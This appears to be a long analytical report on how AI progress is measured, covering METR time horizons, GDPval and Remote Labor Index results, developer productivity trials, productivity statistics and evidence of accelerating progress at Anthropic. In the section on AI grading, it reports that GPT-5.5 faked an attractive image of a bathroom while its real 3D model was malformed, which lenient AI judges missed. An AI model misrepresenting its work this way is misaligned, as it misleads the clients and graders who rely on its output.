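Some of the change in January came from the tasks rather than the models. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement overall. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

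### When a model outgrows the tasks

In May 2026 METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks and stopped giving precise figures for them.

This is because the curve has to extend past most of the data. For example, a model might succeed at 90% of half-hour tasks when the longest tasks available take 8 hours.

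| Success on 8-hour tasks | Calculated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 24 hours |
| 70% | 46 hours |
| 75% | 128 hours |

If there are twenty such tasks, each one accounts for five percentage points, and solving two more would raise the horizon more than fivefold. For the weaker model in the earlier example, going from 20% to 25% on the 8-hour tasks would raise the horizon only from 2 hours to about 2.3, because tasks on both sides of the 50% point constrain the curve.

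The lower end of the Mythos interval still supports the claim that the model could complete tasks of this kind about a working day long with a 50% chance of success, but it isn't enough to establish whether the next model is twice as capable.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had described the January tasks as nearly saturated and called for longer ones. The November update added longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one open-ended task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one working week therefore describes what models can do on tasks with checkable answers much better than what they can do of a researcher's work.

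METR is also trying other measures. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

### How reliable are the human times?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR had timed completions for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March note, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

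Such errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorer in an exam has probably been lucky. The note suggests that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though its estimate ranges from no reduction to 60%.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve real issues in METR's own code, so a job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends reading its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

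METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every task length is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same.

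Errors that increase with task length are more serious because they distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If METR had overestimated the length of only the long tasks, by a factor of two, the true increase would be from 1 hour to 8, or three doublings of more than five months each. METR could also have underestimated the long tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but lacked the data to check.

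### Tidy tasks in a few fields

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained with clear criteria for success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to examine whether the trend held in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth, but the time horizons differed greatly in length. In a January 2026 reply to critics, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons were fairly similar in maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

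Models also do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues found that performance on these tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau, but they could not rule out slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, objects that only six of the original tasks took between two and four hours, and that most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

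Most of METR's tasks are private, which makes direct training on them harder. When METR recalculated horizons without the public tasks, most models' 50% figures moved by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6's scores on them may be genuine, since Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them and the model does well on similar optimisation work elsewhere, but those few tasks still accounted for 40% of the published figure.

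Developers can also train on tasks of the same type. The January reply concedes that any task a program can grade could be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the overestimate is large. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the November pace. If the gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail the chart by that long but grow just as fast.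 Naam says the gap is growing, which would be worse for forecasts because the chart's trend would then be too steep.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

For many jobs a 50% success rate is useless, so readers often look at the 80% horizon instead. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon but was growing at a similar rate. The gap was larger for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. In comments on *METR Time Horizons*, readers noticed that the 80% figures since OpenAI's o3 seemed to have returned to an older, slower trend.

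Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shape of the fitted curve. METR's equation predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. Fitting these failures flattens the curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

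METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about the trend. The apparent slowdown at 80% is therefore weak evidence that progress in reliability has slowed.

Researchers cannot yet measure time horizons at higher success rates. METR estimated in its January reply that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total, or even a perfect model would appear to score below 99%.

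### Why forecasters like it, and what an hour is worth

The time horizon puts models from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra on one scale, and its growth has been close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed maximum, provided that METR can keep making longer tasks. Forecasters can also use it to estimate when AI will reach milestones that people understand, such as completing a month of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

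The same simplicity encourages people to read too much into single values. METR's January reply says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, and that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon.

Even the slope is hard to interpret, because some increases in task length add little difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same difficulty, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of the best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7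 Sonnet in early 2025, so growth in that period may look faster than it was. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

Extrapolating to horizons of months or years is riskier still. Most human projects of that length involve working with other people, which METR's tasks don't, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI that could do any task a person can would arguably have an infinite horizon, in which case horizon growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the assumption about how that happens can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

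Task length is also a poor measure of economic value, because models with the same time horizon can save or add work depending on how long their output takes to check. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and a person must check the result and redo the task if it is wrong. If checking takes 15 minutes, the person spends an average of 45 minutes and saves 15. If checking takes 40 minutes, the person spends an average of 70 minutes, 10 more than without the model.

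Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's reply says the reason is unclear.

Some valuable work barely affects the time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A model that solved them all overnight would save a thousand hours of labour, but those results would support a horizon of only about an hour.

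## Do measures of real work and the economy keep pace with benchmarks?

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, but not whether anyone would pay for the result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) test this more directly by giving models the kind of work that employers and clients pay for and having people compare the output with a professional's. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI.

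### Two samples of paid work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

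Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's without being told which is which, though Grok sometimes mentioned its own name in its work. Each comparison takes more than an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at 47.6%. Human graders agree with each other only 71% of the time.

The RLI, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that people had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that they bought most of these projects from freelancers on Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The final set has 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The average project originally took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

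Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The best agent in the first round met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators agree about 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable because nearly all projects fail. Evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

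Scores on both GDPval and RLI have risen since. The latest GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the latest RLI score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| | First results, 2025 | February 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
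| RLI, projects accepted | 2.5% (Manus) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The record on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) rose from 6 to 38 of 240 projects, far more than chance would explain, but the agents also got better working conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* gives the original budget as $30 per project, and the original time limit was one hour. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised their drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Comparing only models from the July round removes most of the effect of these changes. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, so Fable 5's lead is mostly a difference between models.

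### When AI does the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so the newest GDPval results come from AI judges. Artificial Analysis runs a version, GDPval-AA, in which AI models compare pairs of outputs. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000.

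In July OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on that scale, which implies a 94% chance of beating the human expert. OpenAI's April result for the same model was lower, at 84.9%, even though it counted ties as successes. The model's tools and settings may explain some of the difference.

Lenient judging may explain some of it too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models. On two new models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges can't yet do reliably. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so AI grading is more useful for comparing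 models than for measuring how close they are to professionals.

Even comparisons are getting harder at the top. In November Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, but two other companies' models were within 10 points, and the margins of error were about 26. (Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by setting a DeepSeek model at 1,600, so 1,000 no longer necessarily means human level.)

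GPT-6 Astra's rating in September was about 45 points below its predecessor's, although it did better on several other tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have done less work on each one. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for Astra, up from 18.1% for the older model. A forecaster's estimate of progress between the two models would therefore depend on which test they followed.

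### Why the two tests gave such different pictures

The scoring rules explain little of the gap between 74% and 4%, because both tests count work that is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point instead to the kind of work in each test. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as text or an Office file. RLI evaluators must be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer, so the RLI leans towards animation, audio and 3D design, where models are weaker. One RLI project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, involved making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

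The RLI's software made this worse. Agents worked in a Linux system that can't run Photoshop, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Agents in another setup relied on a separate video generator, so their work had its faults, such as garbled text.

The length of the projects probably matters less. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as human working time rises. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they complete some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person a long time. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law that take people only two hours. The best score was 30%, far below the best on GDPval, although APEX-Agents' designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder may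 therefore not hold outside software.

The two tests disagree about the level of capability but roughly agree about its pace.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | 84.9% | 14 | 2.3-fold |
| RLI | 2.5% | 6.3% | 4 | 2.6-fold |

The close match is partly luck. The RLI percentages represent only 6 and 15 projects, and GPT-5.5 was tested under better conditions. Still, similar progress can look very different on two tests if scores are near the maximum on one and near the minimum on the other.

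In both GDPval and the RLI, the model gets one complete set of instructions and produces one set of files. Real clients change their minds, and employees often have to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the prompt left out some of the context. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham expect that AI with very high scores would change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

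### Does AI make programmers faster?

Field experiments can capture this because they measure people doing their own work. The best known is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

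Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it took 48.

One of the developers wrote in a forum post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that the result was plausible for the models and kind of task studied, but that people would read too much into it. The developer still felt faster with AI, but accepted that the study was a reason to be less sure.

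Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of around 50 minutes could be consistent with the slowdown, despite the apparent conflict, because METR's task lengths reflect a newcomer's pace. A task that takes a newcomer 50 minutes might take a maintainer only 3 to 10, so the model could have performed exactly as its time horizon implied and still been little help to people who already knew the code.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

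METR considers these figures only very weak evidence, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

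Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them but save only 4% on the rest. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the measured saving is 4%. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and got a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favor a high estimate, so the result shows how much selection could matter, not what the true effect was.

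This kind of trial gets less reliable as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the most likely to drop out. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. METR (2026) also surveyed people in May 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced, but warned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately.

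The speedup from AI and the gain in value can differ widely. If AI lets a programmer build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the speedup is tenfold, but there is no gain in value if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of the programmer's usual work.

Extra work elsewhere in a company can also offset individual gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. For example, if writing code takes 40% of a project's time and review takes 20%, halving the writing time shortens the project by a fifth, but doubling the review time cancels that gain.

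### Adoption and profit

Adoption surveys cover the whole economy but measure use, not capability. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

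The Census and Gallup figures can both be right, because Census counts firms and Gallup counts people. If the quarter of firms that use AI are mostly large, they could employ half the workforce. But an employee who asks a chatbot to polish one email a day counts as a daily user, and so does one who hands it whole projects. Employees could therefore start using AI for much more of their work without changing these figures.

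McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is weak evidence that the benefits have stalled, because a company whose gain grows from 1% to 10% of profit answers yes both times. Competition can also lead companies to pass the gains on to customers. If every law firm halves the cost of reviewing a contract and halves its price, clients save money while the firms' profit margins stay the same.

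### Productivity statistics and the J-curve

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by more than 2% in 2024. AI probably explains little of that improvement, since only about one business in twenty told the Census Bureau in early 2024 that it used AI. The quarterly figures are noisy. Productivity fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at an annual rate of more than 3% in the second.

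Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, firms must also invest in training, data and new ways of working. Statisticians count the wages spent on these investments but mostly don't count the results as output.

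A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them reorganise the firm's records and retrain their colleagues, so output falls to 90. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 120 units with the new process. Measured productivity drops by 10%, stays there, then jumps by a third, tracing a J shape over time. The drop is misleading because the ten workers were building something useful, and the jump is misleading because it leaves out the 20 units the firm gave up to get it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity in 2017 by 15.9%.

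The J-curve could explain away any disappointing figure, so it needs independent support. If it is correct, firms should be spending heavily on reorganisation now, and those that started early should later outperform similar firms that didn't. If neither happens, the J-curve is a poor explanation for flat productivity.

### Does a flat economy count against rapid progress?

An insurer whose model decides 95% of claims correctly still needs staff to check every decision, because nobody knows in advance which 5% are wrong. Some claims depend on agreements with customers that only employees remember, and the model can't use those until someone writes them down. Engineers also have to connect the model to the claims system, and regulators may require a person to approve each refusal. Even if all this works, cheaper processing won't cause more accidents, so the insurer will need fewer hours of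 work. National output will rise only when the people it no longer needs produce something else.

Errors and missing context are at least partly limits of capability, so they should count against claims about what AI can do. Regulation and weak demand shouldn't, because they would limit the economic effect of even a perfect model. An economic total combines the effects of all four, so it can't show on its own which one is limiting AI's economic effect.

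The totals are also too large for early effects to stand out. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect in that time, 4.6%, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. Many AI researchers would call this estimate far too low, but even a gain ten times as large would add only about 0.6 points a year, which is easy to miss for several years in a series that swings by several points from quarter to quarter. AI companies' revenue is also small relative to the economy. In August 2026, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

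The opposing argument is that the delay depends on capability. Electric motors were of little use until owners rebuilt their factories around them, but a model that could do a freelancer's entire job would need very little reorganisation. A client could send it the same brief and pay less. If such models existed, online freelance work should change within months, so seeing no change would be good evidence that they didn't exist.

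The RLI supports this argument for 2025. According to Scale Labs, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the failed projects and missing pieces in 36%. Clients could not have fixed these problems through retraining or reorganisation. Sceptics who pointed to the small economic effect were right that exam-style benchmarks had given a misleading impression of how much paid work models could do. Capability was still improving, however, as the record RLI score rose more than sixfold in under a year.

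A flat figure is therefore stronger evidence against rapid progress when capable models have been available for longer and face fewer obstacles to affecting it. Fable 5 was released in June 2026, so a flat national productivity figure for that year would be almost no evidence about what the model can do. The same figure in 2035 would be much harder to explain if models had been passing most RLI projects for years. For the near future, freelance software and design are better places to look for an effect, because clients can switch to AI without reorganizing a company or waiting for regulatory approval.

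## Has progress sped up, and is AI itself the cause?

Economic statistics change too slowly to show whether AI has been improving faster over the past two years, so researchers look for a change of pace in capability scores. An acceleration in those scores doesn't prove that AI systems are speeding up their own development, because a new training technique or a larger budget could also cause it.

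### Eight curves for four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, the machine-learning programming test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. Below, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

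| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | y = a + bt, fitted twice | Constant within each group |
| Straight line with at most one bend | y = a + bt on each side | Constant before and after the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct<sup>2</sup> | Rises by the same amount each year |
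| Power law | y = a + b(t + t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup> | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be<sup>ct</sup> | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t) | Becomes infinite at t<sub>0</sub> |

A flexible curve can match old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with later scores. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

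Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. This held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, so it showed no sign of a speed-up.

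In the best-fitting curve, reasoning models improve at a constant pace, but several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The two kinds of curve soon give different forecasts. If an index gained 14 points this year, it would gain 28 more over the next two years at a constant pace, but about 52 if the pace grew by half each year.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that showed it concentrate on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

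WeirdML is a programming test too, so subject matter alone can't explain why it differs. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The speed-up may therefore be limited to maths and code tests with conditions similar to those in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could also have missed a real change.

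AI's help with research probably didn't cause the 2024 speed-up. nostalgebraist points out that nobody proposed this explanation at the time because AI agents weren't yet good enough. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which arrived along with heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Human researchers had found a technique that roughly doubled the pace, so AI isn't necessarily the cause of a later doubling at another company.

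### Where the line bends

Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two joined straight lines to its AECI scores, a method described in the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the "slope ratio". When the company tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, this ratio was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the lines met.

A simplified calculation shows why the answers differ so much. Anthropic later reported that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. If the old trend held until T years before Mythos Preview, and a straight line then ran up to the new model's score:

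slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| Bend in the line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 1.9 |
| 3 months before | 2.7 |
| 7 weeks before | 4.2 |

Every row in the table describes the same model with the same score. Anthropic fitted its lines to more models than this, but the table covers almost the whole range between Anthropic's two ratios. The 5.8-point jump, equal to about five months of the old trend, was much better established than any new rate of progress.

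Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above the old trend, within its margin of error. One possible explanation is Mythos Preview's size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute, progress could slow again once compute returned to trend. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump.

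The release of Opus 4.7 doesn't establish whether Mythos Preview had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. The model scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't change the trend in the company's best models. Any help that Mythos Preview gave researchers would also take time to show up in new models.

Later releases made a single jump less plausible. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a chart of AECI scores that METR published in November. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. Extrapolating from that fit gives less progress over the next year than treating the whole rise as a change in slope.

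### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's chart comes from its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

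METR's evaluators saw test results for unreleased models, but they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was the AECI trend.

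| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI slope for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that slope | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI slope with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A slope of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in almost two. The confidence interval excludes 1 (no speed-up), but it covers uncertainty only within METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable choices lowered the estimate to 1.1, so the estimated acceleration depends heavily on the method.

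Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier figure was about 1.7, and that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change, could have explained the data from public models alone. The unreleased models count against that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

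The public ECI gives a similar figure for the industry. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is 1.4 times the earlier pace of 14 points a year. The two scores come from different editions of the index, and an error of three points either way would put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.6. Anthropic's best score rose 24 points over the same year, from 150 to 174, so part of its faster progress was catching up with the industry's best.

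METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Developers may have overfitted their models to the benchmarks, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR doesn't know how well the results apply to broader, less clearly defined work.

Anthropic's redactions stop readers from checking most of the argument beyond AECI. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Seeing this evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

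METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety work before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR employee on the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

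### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

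If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. This mismatch is a reason to revise those forecasts, but also to check the new estimate carefully.

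nostalgebraist has a rival explanation. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, and the industry did not double its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore simply have started to benefit later from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR's baseline would then come from a period when Anthropic was behind on this technique.

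More data could help decide between these explanations. If Anthropic was late to adopt a technique, its progress should settle at a new constant pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better models increasingly speed up the research, progress should keep accelerating unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. One year of AECI scores is too short to distinguish steady progress from slight acceleration. OpenAI's steeper fall in pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't resolve the question either, since a backlog of human research could explain much of that change.

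Tadepalli accepts that AI has helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments also use compute. Counting the increase in compute for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

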